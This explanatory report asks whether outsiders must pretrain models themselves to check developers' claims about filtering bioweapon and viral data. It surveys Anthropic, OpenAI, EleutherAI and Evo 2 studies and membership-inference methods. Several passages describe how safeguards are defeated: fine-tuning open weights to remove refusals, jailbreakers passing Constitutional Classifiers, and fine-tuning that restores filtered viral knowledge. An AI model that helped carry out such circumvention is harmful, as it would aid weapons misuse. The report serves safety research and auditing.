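# Whether Outsiders Must Pretrain Models Themselves to Verify AI Developers' Safety Claims

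## What do developers claim about pretraining, and what would count as checking it?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of written material to produce text and, in recent systems, code and actions on a computer. Developers say they take steps during training to make these models safer. In 2025 and 2026, several reported removing dangerous or unwanted material, such as text about biological weapons, before the model learns from it. People outside the company usually cannot see the training text, the filter, or a version of the model trained without the filter. Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can check such a claim anyway or have to train comparable models themselves. The answer affects what auditors and regulators should ask for and who should have the computing power to run the experiments.

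### Pretraining, post-training and filters

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most text. The training program gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. For a text of T tokens, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to token xₜ based on the tokens before it. Nobody chooses which facts the model picks up. If the corpus contains enough text about tax law or viruses, the model gets better at predicting such text, which in practice means learning a good deal of tax law or virology.

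The AI company Reflection pretrained its first model, Beam, on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 processors for about 22 days, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of the two models took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 240 years on a single processor.

A freshly pretrained model does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs. Developers also teach the model to refuse requests at this stage. Post-training used to be a small addition to pretraining, but it has grown. Reflection's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 processors for four weeks, more than pretraining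 did. So when a finished model behaves safely, either stage could be the reason.

A data filter removes documents from the corpus before a model is trained on it. Most developers keep their filters private, so the clearest description comes from outside the large companies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, published in full a filter for text related to biological weapons. To build a blocklist, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched the whole corpus for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need further checks and stayed in the corpus. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents, which estimated the probability that each one was dangerous.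 The filter removed documents that scored above a set threshold. In one version, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. The classifier stage used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The threshold for a classifier that filters pretraining data trades missed dangerous documents against discarded harmless ones. Suppose an invented developer, Larch, has a corpus of 20 billion documents, of which 200,000 explain how to grow and spread dangerous viruses. Larch's classifier catches 95% of these, leaving 10,000 in the corpus. If it also flags 1% of the harmless documents, Larch discards about 200 million of them, more than a thousand for every dangerous document it removes. Larch can raise the threshold to keep more harmless text, but more dangerous documents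 will stay in too. Running a blocklist first takes little compute and gives the classifier fewer harmless documents to misjudge, but any dangerous document that avoids the listed words never reaches the classifier and stays in the corpus.

Losses on this scale do occur. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) notes that lists of banned sites and keywords can accidentally discard a large amount of data. When Reflection tried a widely used set of quality rules on the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen for Beam, the rules would have deleted 80 to 88% of the tokens in each subject. Those rules are meant to remove junk and are unrelated to weapons. Still, a developer that says "we filtered the data" could have removed anything from a small part of a subject to most of it.

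Filtering pretraining data is appealing as a safety measure because users cannot extract knowledge that a model never learned. A model trained only to refuse still has the knowledge, and users keep finding prompts that get it out. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. OpenAI concedes in its gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune such a model to bypass its refusals, and that the company could not then revoke access. O'Brien and colleagues write that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing protections against tampering, while their own filtered models withstood far more. They also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information well when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool can restore some of the capability that filtering removed.

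### What developers have disclosed

Little has been published about pretraining data filtering, given how much depends on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss card has one sentence on the subject. The company filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, adds that the company also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their weight. This makes the filter's effect harder to isolate, because if gpt-oss turns out to be weak at virology, the reduced weighting might be responsible instead.

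Google's descriptions are even shorter. In March 2025, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) described "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. Sixteen months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covered three aims in one sentence: keeping benchmark questions out of the training data, preventing the model from reciting its training data, and reducing "the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". A later passage mentions removing certain personal information and other sensitive data. The report doesn't give the filtering method, the amount of data removed or any test of whether the filtering worked.

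The Beam report is the most interesting of these because it is so open about everything else. Reflection gives the peak learning rate to nine significant figures and counts its web pages, from 245 billion raw to 97 billion after removing exact duplicates, but it covers safety filtering in one paragraph. The report's introduction mentions filtering out "harmful content", but that paragraph lists duplicates, personal data and material that is not safe for work, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training. On that description, the filter did not target weapons-related text, though someone who read only the introduction could easily think it did.

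By 2025, several leading developers, including Google and OpenAI, had mentioned filtering for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that year that none had given "precise details about what data was filtered, how it was filtered", how much was removed, or how the developer judged the filter's success. The later reports from Google and Reflection add little detail.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure, scoring each year how much AI companies publish about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. The fall should be read with some caution, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine carried over unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several stricter. Five indicators covered the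 properties of the training data: its size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether anyone could reproduce it. Companies averaged 15% on these five, and eight of the 13, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored zero. The average across all 13 was 31% on how they acquired the data.

The most important indicator here is outside access, meaning whether at least one financially independent party can directly inspect the training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned a single point for data properties, for disclosing the size of the dataset. That leaves IBM, which scored full marks, and possibly the business-software company Writer as the only developers of the 13 to have named such a party.

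Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, scored OpenAI's o3 model in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The graders gave zero to OpenAI's statement that its pipeline includes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", because it lacked substance. Their example of an adequate answer is not demanding. It lists six processing steps, such as removing duplicates and removing images of child abuse. They would accept a phrase like "a classifier trained on Wikipedia data" as an account of how one step works.

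IBM's score shows that a company can publish this much and stay in business. Wan and colleagues suggest that other companies publish less because of copyright lawsuits and competition. But a high score would not settle a safety claim, because the index scores companies on what they disclose, and a disclosure can be wrong. None of its 100 indicators covers whether a pretraining filter had any effect, since those on how well safety measures work concern only post-training.

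Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported that by March 2026 they could find no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They found five from other developers, mostly small open-source teams, and judged four of them good enough. The European Commission was not due to gain enforcement powers until later that year. Even if every developer complied, outsiders would mainly learn what data went into a model, and would still not know what difference filtering that data made.

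### Four kinds of claim

The claim "We filtered the data to make the model safer" can mean several things, and evidence that supports one can be useless for another. The example of Larch's virus filter is enough to show how they differ.

Larch might mean that it ran the filter over the entire corpus. This is a process claim, which is a claim about what somebody did. It is false if, for example, a batch of licensed journals arrived late and an engineer loaded it without filtering. The evidence is in records: the filter's code, the job log, and the list of files that went in and came out.

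It might mean that the corpus the model learned from contains no virus manuals. That is a content claim, and the process claim does not imply it. Larch can run its filter on every document and still leave 10,000 manuals in the corpus, because the classifier misses one in twenty. The misses are unlikely to be random. If Larch trained the classifier on English web pages, the remaining manuals may well be in other languages or in badly scanned books. To check the content claim, somebody has to look at the corpus.

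The outcome claim is that the finished model cannot give useful help with growing dangerous viruses, and the evidence for it comes from testing the model. A capable model trained on a clean corpus might still give such help by working out the missing steps from ordinary virology or reading them on the web. A good test result also doesn't prove that the corpus was clean, since post-training might have made the model refuse the questions, or the model might be too weak at biology to answer them.

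The causal claim is that the filter reduced the model's hazardous knowledge. Suppose Larch tests its filtered model on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model scores 30% on the biology questions, where guessing among four answers would give 25%. The filter's effect is the difference between two scores, S(without) − S(with), and Larch has reported only the second. If the same model trained without the filter would have scored 60%, the filter removed nearly all the hazardous biology knowledge that the benchmark measures. If it would have scored 32%, the filter did almost nothing, because the model would have scored close to chance anyway.

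The claim that a filter did no harm has the same form. When a developer says that filtering left its model's knowledge of ordinary biology intact, it is comparing that model with one trained on the unfiltered text, so someone must have trained the second model too. Matched runs, which are two or more training runs identical except for one change, make this comparison possible. Even then, small differences mean little, because runs vary with their random starting point and with the sample of data. When Reflection compares training recipes, it treats a change of less than 5% in its measure of efficiency as noise.

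Most of the public statements above are process claims that also state an aim. Google filtered Gemma 3's data "to reduce the likelihood" of harmful output, and OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss data "to improve the safety of the model". Readers can easily mistake these aims for results, and the developers have little reason to correct the mistake. Anthropic has gone further and published measured results from its own filtering experiments.

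### What an outsider might be allowed to do

The other half of the question is access. An outsider can have more or less of it, roughly in this order:

1. Use of the model. The outsider sends questions to Larch's model and reads the answers, as any customer can.
2. Weights. With a copy of the model itself, the outsider can examine its internal workings and can fine-tune it, for instance to strip out the refusals and see what knowledge lies underneath.
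3. Checkpoints. These are saved copies of the weights from different points in training. They let the outsider see when a skill appeared, and test the model as it stood before post-training.
4. Data and logs. The outsider can search Larch's corpus for virus manuals, read the code of the filter, and compare the record of the training run with Larch's account of it.
5. A commissioned run. The outsider designs an experiment, for example the same model with and without the filter, and Larch carries it out on its own machines.
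6. Independent training. The outsider trains the models from scratch and controls every choice.

The items on this list up to and including data and logs are forms of audit access, since the outsider inspects what already exists. The last item is outside pretraining access, if the run is large enough to bear on the developer's claim. A commissioned run doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it creates new evidence but the developer's staff carry it out.

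These checks are listed in order of increasing control over the experiment, but an outsider with more control does not always learn more about Larch. A university group that trains its own pair of models will know those models thoroughly, but it can't tell whether a batch of journals slipped past Larch's filter unless Larch shares its corpus. The group might learn more about that from an afternoon with Larch's logs than from a month of training.

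People who want independent training put most weight on the causal claim. A developer that runs its own comparison has a product to sell, and it chooses the size of the models, the tests, the threshold, when to stop and whether to publish the result. An auditor can confirm that the files match the description, but can't know what would have happened without the filter until somebody trains a model without it. On this view, outsiders who can never run that experiment have to take the developer's word for the claim that matters most. Training in the open also lets others build on the work. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, released their filtered and unfiltered models so that other researchers could study the effects of removing part of the data. The case for independent training assumes that outsiders can get enough computing power and that what they find in their own models carries over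 to the developer's.

The opposing view is that developers should do the training and outsiders should check it. Developers already have the corpus and the hardware, and they usually run trial models anyway. Reflection, for example, requires every change to its pretraining recipe to be tested on a series of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, before the full-size run. Adding a comparison with and without a safety filter to such a system should cost far less than building a second system outside. It would also test the developer's own filter on the developer's own data, whereas an outside group with a different corpus and a smaller model would only test something similar. Auditors could choose the comparison in advance, then use the data, logs and checkpoints to confirm that the developer ran it as agreed. Some would also place an embedded evaluator, employed by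 an independent organisation, inside the company to watch. All this depends on developers being much more open than the 2025 index found them to be, and on auditors being able to tell an honest run from one arranged to look good.

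## Why could outsiders not settle the dispute over Anthropic's filtering results?

In August 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on filtering weapons information out of pretraining data, with far more detail than Google or OpenAI had given about their own filters. Some months later, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company had considered such filtering and decided against it. The two accounts seem to conflict. People outside the company wanted to know why, and a page or two from Anthropic could have answered most of their questions.

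### The 2025 experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They needed a classifier but had no labelled documents to test one on, so they generated some. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of the model without safety training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark.

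Anthropic tried six kinds of classifier. The one that needed the least compute searched for names on a list of dangerous items. Another kind checked whether a model trained on harmful text predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful, performed best. Its F1 score was 0.96, where 1 would mean that it flagged every harmful document and no harmless ones, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to be practical.

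That ranking did not hold on real data. When the researchers had the small model flag documents and the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them, the model they trained on the result did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and they ended up using the small classifier alone. A developer could therefore report its classifier's accuracy honestly and still give auditors a poor guide to how the filter affects a model.

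They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool to keep the number of examples equal. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each).

Anthropic's headline number was a 33% reduction, which takes some unpacking. Guessing alone gives 25% on WMDP, so the researchers subtracted 25 from both scores before comparing them:

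relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Subtracting the chance score is sensible, because without the subtraction the fall would look like 9%, which understates the change. But the metric doesn't show how much the model knew to begin with. A much stronger model that dropped from 85% to 65% would have a relative score of 40/60, also 0.67, so its developer could report the same 33% reduction for a fall of 20 points instead of 2.9.

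If we assume, as a rough approximation, that a model has learned some answers and guesses the rest, then Anthropic's unfiltered model had learned about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered one about 8. The imaginary strong model would drop from 80 to 53. So the filter removed a third of a small amount of knowledge, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it would also remove a third of a large amount.

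The fall is probably real. If the margins are standard errors, the difference is about five times its own standard error. But the researchers tried several filtering thresholds and based their headline result on one of them, so it may slightly overstate the fall.

They also tested whether filtering damaged useful abilities, using general exam questions, the chemistry and biology subset of those questions, mathematics, prose and code. Filtering did not seem to hurt performance on four of the five. The mathematics results were noisy, with the filtered model doing worse at some thresholds and better at others. When the filter was too aggressive, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most.

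Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as "medium". They don't give the number of training tokens or the share of the corpus that the filter removed, and they don't say whether Anthropic used the filter on any Claude model it sells. They leave measuring how much dangerous capability an attacker could restore, by fine-tuning the model or by putting the missing information in the prompt, to later work.

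### Why Anthropic decided against filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained the company's decision in a post on X in the first half of 2026. (Someone replying to the post called *Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, last year's paper and hoped for new experiments in the second half of 2026.) Wei granted that filtering, where it works, protects against both trick prompts and stolen weights.

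But Wei wrote that when Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, the effect on the model's abilities in those fields was relatively small. Broader filtering gave mixed results. He thought more research might have improved them, but that this would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models did their own research with tools. His conclusions applied only to chemical and biological weapons, and he did not rule out filtering for other purposes, such as removing papers about how developers keep AI systems under control.

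Wei's post gave no scores, model sizes or description of the filters, so outsiders had no figures on filtering to dispute. Anthropic has published far more about the method he preferred, Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge against an early version. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours.

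Much of the apparent conflict between Wei and Chen disappears if they were answering different questions. Chen and colleagues asked whether a filter could lower a dangerous score without hurting useful ones. Wei asked whether filtering could make a model so unhelpful with weapons that Anthropic could rely on it. A drop from roughly 12 known answers to 8 meets Chen's standard but falls far short of Wei's. "Relatively small" is a fair description of 2.9 points. The two accounts also agree about broad filtering, since Chen and colleagues had already found that an overly aggressive filter hurt ordinary chemistry and biology. The accounts differ most in tone. The 2025 post's conclusion that filtering "effectively improves model safety while preserving usefulness" is generous given its numbers.

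This reconciliation is plausible, but it depends on a guess about which experiments Wei meant. He may have meant the 2025 runs, in which case Anthropic took a harsher view of results that were already public. Or Anthropic may have repeated the work on larger models and found that the effect shrank, which would be an important result that nobody outside the company has been able to examine.

Some forum readers suggested that more capable models work out the missing material from what they still know. Others thought that Anthropic had moved to a cheaper approach without testing filtering much further, and pointed out that several of Wei's reasons were predictions. Public research doesn't settle which explanation is right, though *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, found that even low-quality classifiers can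 be highly effective given enough pretraining compute.

### Do search tools undo the benefit?

Wei's argument about tools applies even to a perfect filter. Suppose that Larch, the invented developer with the virus filter, builds one. Its model has no knowledge of dangerous virology, has lost no ordinary biology, and can't be fine-tuned to regain the dangerous knowledge. A user then gives the model a search engine, and it finds the papers that the filter removed from its training data and helps the user apply them. To prevent this, Larch has to train the model to refuse, or monitor its searches and answers. Wei argues that if those safeguards work, Larch never needed the filter.

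The last step leaves out the fact that refusals and monitors sometimes fail. When they do, a model without the knowledge has to find it first. How much that slows an attacker depends on how much of the dangerous material is online and how hard it is to recognise and piece together. The filter adds very little protection when any search turns up the material. It should add more when the useful details are scattered or hard to find.

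*Deep Ignorance* instead argues in a footnote that an attacker who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model would add little. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, has since changed his mind. In autumn 2026 he wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of the previous summer. He knows how to code, but he still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a filtered model could help someone a great deal with documents they already have.

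O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models and worries that his paper made it look too good, although the paper reported that none of the defences it tested withstood an attack combining fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt. Filtering's limits are more serious for open-weight models because the attacker chooses the tools and can switch off any monitor. Anthropic runs its models on its own servers and can monitor what they retrieve, an alternative to filtering that developers of open-weight models lack.

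Researchers could measure how much tools matter by giving a matched pair of models, one filtered and one unfiltered, the same search engine and the same expert-designed tasks, then seeing how much of the gap between them remained. The multiple-choice questions in the 2025 study mostly test what a model remembers, so they are little help in measuring this. Wei wrote that Anthropic also tried filtering "this kind of data", meaning something to do with tool use, and that it gave too little assurance. He might have meant filtering training examples of models doing research or filtering the pages that a model retrieves while working, which would be quite different experiments.

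### Did Anthropic filter Claude Opus 4?

One forum commenter linked Wei's statement to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. According to the commenter, Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material out of the training data, hoping to keep the model below a risk threshold, but the model had not ended up conclusively below it.

The part about the threshold is correct. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses it if it can give people with a basic scientific education significant help with CBRN weapons. The company must then apply stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model needed these protections, so it released the model with them as a precaution.

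One reason was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the limit of acceptable risk and judged the result too close to that limit to be reassuring.

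The part about filtering is harder to confirm. In the card, Anthropic describes cleaning and filtering the training data with methods "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean a filter for weapons information, or just a program that discards badly written web pages. The chapter on CBRN testing doesn't mention a pretraining filter. Neither does the list of protections against misuse in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which includes classifiers, monitoring and rewards for people who report ways around them. The safeguards report from the same month has no filter in its plan either.

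That is weak evidence against the commenter, because the public safeguards report is redacted and a company has little reason to list a measure that didn't work. The commenter may well have known something. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, described the general problem in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She said that large developers have the resources to filter, and "who knows if they do it".

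Even if Anthropic confirmed that it had used a filter on Claude Opus 4, outsiders would not know whether the filter had worked. The model beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while two earlier Claude models had each beaten them on 18. It also did clearly better than its predecessor on several other biology tasks. A filter could produce that pattern by holding back weapons knowledge while general ability rose. Chance could also produce it, since Anthropic warned that human grading made the 33-question test unreliable. The company also gave the model search tools in its knowledge tests, which could have made up for much of the knowledge a filter had removed. Somebody would need a second Claude Opus 4, trained without the filter, to tell these explanations apart.

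### Which questions needed new training?

A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* welcomed the statement but argued that the field needed more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. He replied to Wei with a list of questions, several of them based on his own team's experience. When his team replaced the documents it removed with general biology text, most of the damage to harmless knowledge disappeared. If Anthropic used random web pages instead, its mixed results might reflect that choice more than any limit of filtering. Answering the questions would require very different amounts of access.

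| Question to Anthropic | What disclosure would give | What audit access would add | When new training is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the filter a simple blocklist or a system with several stages? | A description | The code and job logs, to confirm it | Only to try a better filter |
| What text replaced the removed documents? | A description | The list of training files | If Anthropic never tried related harmless text |
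| Were the tests textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts? | The names of the tests and the scores | A chance to run harder tests on the saved models | If Anthropic kept no matched pair |
| How much neighbouring science did the model lose for each reduction in dangerous ability? | The scores at each threshold | Fresh measurements on the saved models | If Anthropic tried too few thresholds |
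| Did extra training on safe text repair the loss? | Yes or no, with scores | Checkpoints to test | Fine-tuning only, if Anthropic never tried it |
| Did Anthropic do these runs, or extrapolate from simpler ones? | One sentence | Logs and checkpoints, to confirm it | If it extrapolated |

The last question matters most because the answers to the others depend on it. If Anthropic trained matched pairs of models with narrow and broad filters and kept them, outsiders could learn nearly everything on the list without pretraining anything. They could also test the tools argument on the saved models. If Anthropic extrapolated instead, there are no such models to inspect, and outsiders could not learn from its records what a broad filter does to a large model. Someone would have to train such a model, perhaps Anthropic itself in a commissioned run.

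New training would also be the only way to test the co-author's answer to Wei's worry about science. He proposed that a developer pretrain one model on filtered data and offer it to nearly everyone, then continue training a copy on the removed material and restrict that copy to registered users such as biologists. It may not be possible to tell from Anthropic's existing models whether the copy would catch up with a model trained on all the data from the start.

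Outside groups were poorly placed to do this work. The co-author wrote that EleutherAI and another research group, Geodesic Research, wanted to study how filtering's effect changes with model size but lacked the computing power. He added that he would be delighted if Anthropic had already done the research and would publish it. Outsiders had met the same difficulty in 2025, when O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's positive result as similar to his own but found both hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. The three groups had used different filters, data and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement.

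A scaling study by outsiders would show whether a well-built filter can work on larger models, and so whether Wei's pessimism holds in general. It couldn't show why Anthropic's filter had disappointed, since the cause might lie in a classifier or a corpus that only Anthropic has. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have published the experiments behind Wei's post, and outsiders still don't know whether there are any models to inspect.

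## How much can outsiders learn from the finished model alone?

Outsiders can't access Anthropic's experimental models, if the company kept any, but they can pay to use its finished ones, and anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Even if the developer discloses nothing about training, an outsider can test a finished model, most simply by asking it questions. With the weights, an outsider can also train the model further to see whether a missing ability returns, or search its predictions for statistical traces of a particular text.

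### Asking the model questions

An outsider can test an outcome claim directly by questioning the model. To check Larch's claim that its model can't give useful help with dangerous viruses, an outsider can ask it several hundred expert-written questions and count the good answers, without knowing anything about the filter. Good answers refute the claim, but bad answers are harder to interpret because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to what it learned.

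*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI's released gpt-oss model scored 0.0 on one set of free-response questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI then trained a copy with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero, and trained it further on biology problems and web browsing. That copy beat the human experts' score on the same test. Some of the gain was new skill, but taking the original zero as a sign of missing knowledge would have been a serious mistake. The copy still had gaps on other tests, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it fell short of experts.

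SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, contributed four more tests. On average the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, and roughly 3 to 5 points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions, so nobody could test them without the company's cooperation. An outsider could fine-tune the public weights instead, but might not make the model as capable, because OpenAI used its own best training methods and assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

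OpenAI also tried to judge the effect of its changes to the training data. It had no second gpt-oss for comparison, so it used o4-mini, which had similar general scores but whose biology text had not been halved in the same way. After removing refusals from both models, OpenAI found them about equally good at biology and concluded that the halving had made little difference. This is weak evidence because the two were not matched runs, and any other difference in their training could have hidden an effect.

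### Testing Evo 2's missing viruses

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. It learned to predict nucleotides, the four chemical letters of the genetic code, from about nine trillion of them. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, built it with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. For safety, the developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans and all other animals and plants. The developers kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria.

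The developers released the training data as well as the weights, so anyone can search the data to check the claim about its contents. The exclusion's effect on the model is harder to establish. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues reported two checks in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The first found that Evo 2 had high perplexity on eukaryotic viruses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each letter in a sequence. It is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between, so a model that guessed evenly among the four letters would score 4. The second check found no correlation between the probabilities Evo 2 gave to mutated viral proteins and laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked.

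Brixi and colleagues fairly called these results consistent with the exclusion having its intended effect. The Arc Institute's later summary, *Evo 2: One Year Later*, goes further and says the developers had verified that the exclusions "weaken language modeling and downstream prediction on human viruses". *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, repeats this as a finding. But this is a causal claim based on evidence from one model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, point out that we don't know how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. Some viruses may be hard for any model to predict. When Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral data, they found only one family of viruses for which they could be confident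 that the filter had hurt mutation predictions.

Two groups tried to restore the missing ability. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people and tested it on 12 others. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophage genomes. Two of the paper's six authors had also co-written the Evo 2 paper, so this was not entirely an outside test.

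On the 12 unseen viruses, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, barely better than uniform guessing, and fell to 3.55 after fine-tuning on human viruses. It also fell to 3.73 in the control, which had seen no human viruses, so more than a third of the improvement had nothing to do with the excluded data. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, though with 12 genomes the test could easily have missed a real effect. On the viruses used for fine-tuning, perplexity dropped to 2.16, so the model had learned those genomes much better than viruses in general.

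Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could pick out mutations that help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random mutation that helps the virus escape above a random one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing, the copy trained on human viruses reached 0.59, and an existing specialist tool reached 0.8.

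Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found a larger recovery. When they repeated the comparison with laboratory measurements on 16 sets of viral mutations, about 29 processor-hours of fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter. The recovery depended on how closely the test viruses were related to those in the fine-tuning data. For an unseen species from a genus represented in that data, perplexity fell to the level of harmless training data in less than one processor-hour. When they held out a whole genus, perplexity fell by about 20% in one experiment and did not fall significantly in the other.

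Wei and colleagues stress that the correlation is modest and that their results don't show Evo 2 to be a real-world threat. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the AI governance group GovAI reasonably concludes from both studies that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse a model but doesn't block them outright.

The main difficulty with this kind of test is that fine-tuning teaches a model new things as well as bringing out what it already contains. That is a serious problem for measuring how much the filter removed, but not for estimating what an attacker could achieve with the missing data, since the attacker benefits either way. A weak attempt at fine-tuning can also make a filter look stronger than it is. Black and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune Evo 2 on stretches of a million letters, its full range, and cut them to about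 4,000, which may have limited the model's performance.

### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a finished model whether a particular text was in its training data. Training on a text usually makes the model assign it a slightly higher probability, so the tester turns the model's probabilities into a score and flags every text that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Anyone who wants to accuse a developer of training on a document needs a very low false positive rate.

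Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that it barely beat guessing in most settings. The models had trained on an enormous amount of text and only a few times on each piece, so any single text had little effect on them. Texts in the training data were also hard to tell from texts outside it, because new documents share so much wording with old ones.

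Some studies had reported better results, but many of them compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it, and a program can often tell old text from new without using the model. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mismatches affect scores. They matched training texts to unseen ones on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, then tried 18 methods on the open OLMo 2 models. The best average AUC was 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, scores moved by as much as 0.42, enough to make a test that is no better than chance look excellent.

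Stronger methods compare the model with reference models that did not train on the text. Every model will assign a high probability to a simple document, so the tester checks whether the tested model assigns it a higher probability than the reference models do. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters each, and used 128 of them in each attack. The attacks clearly beat guessing, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, and changing only the order of the training data could flip the verdict on a single text.

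Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest evidence in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo 2's training data and the exact order in which it was used. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the billion-parameter version, but swapped in one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents they had prepared. The official model served as a nearly identical comparison that had not been trained on any of the inserted documents.

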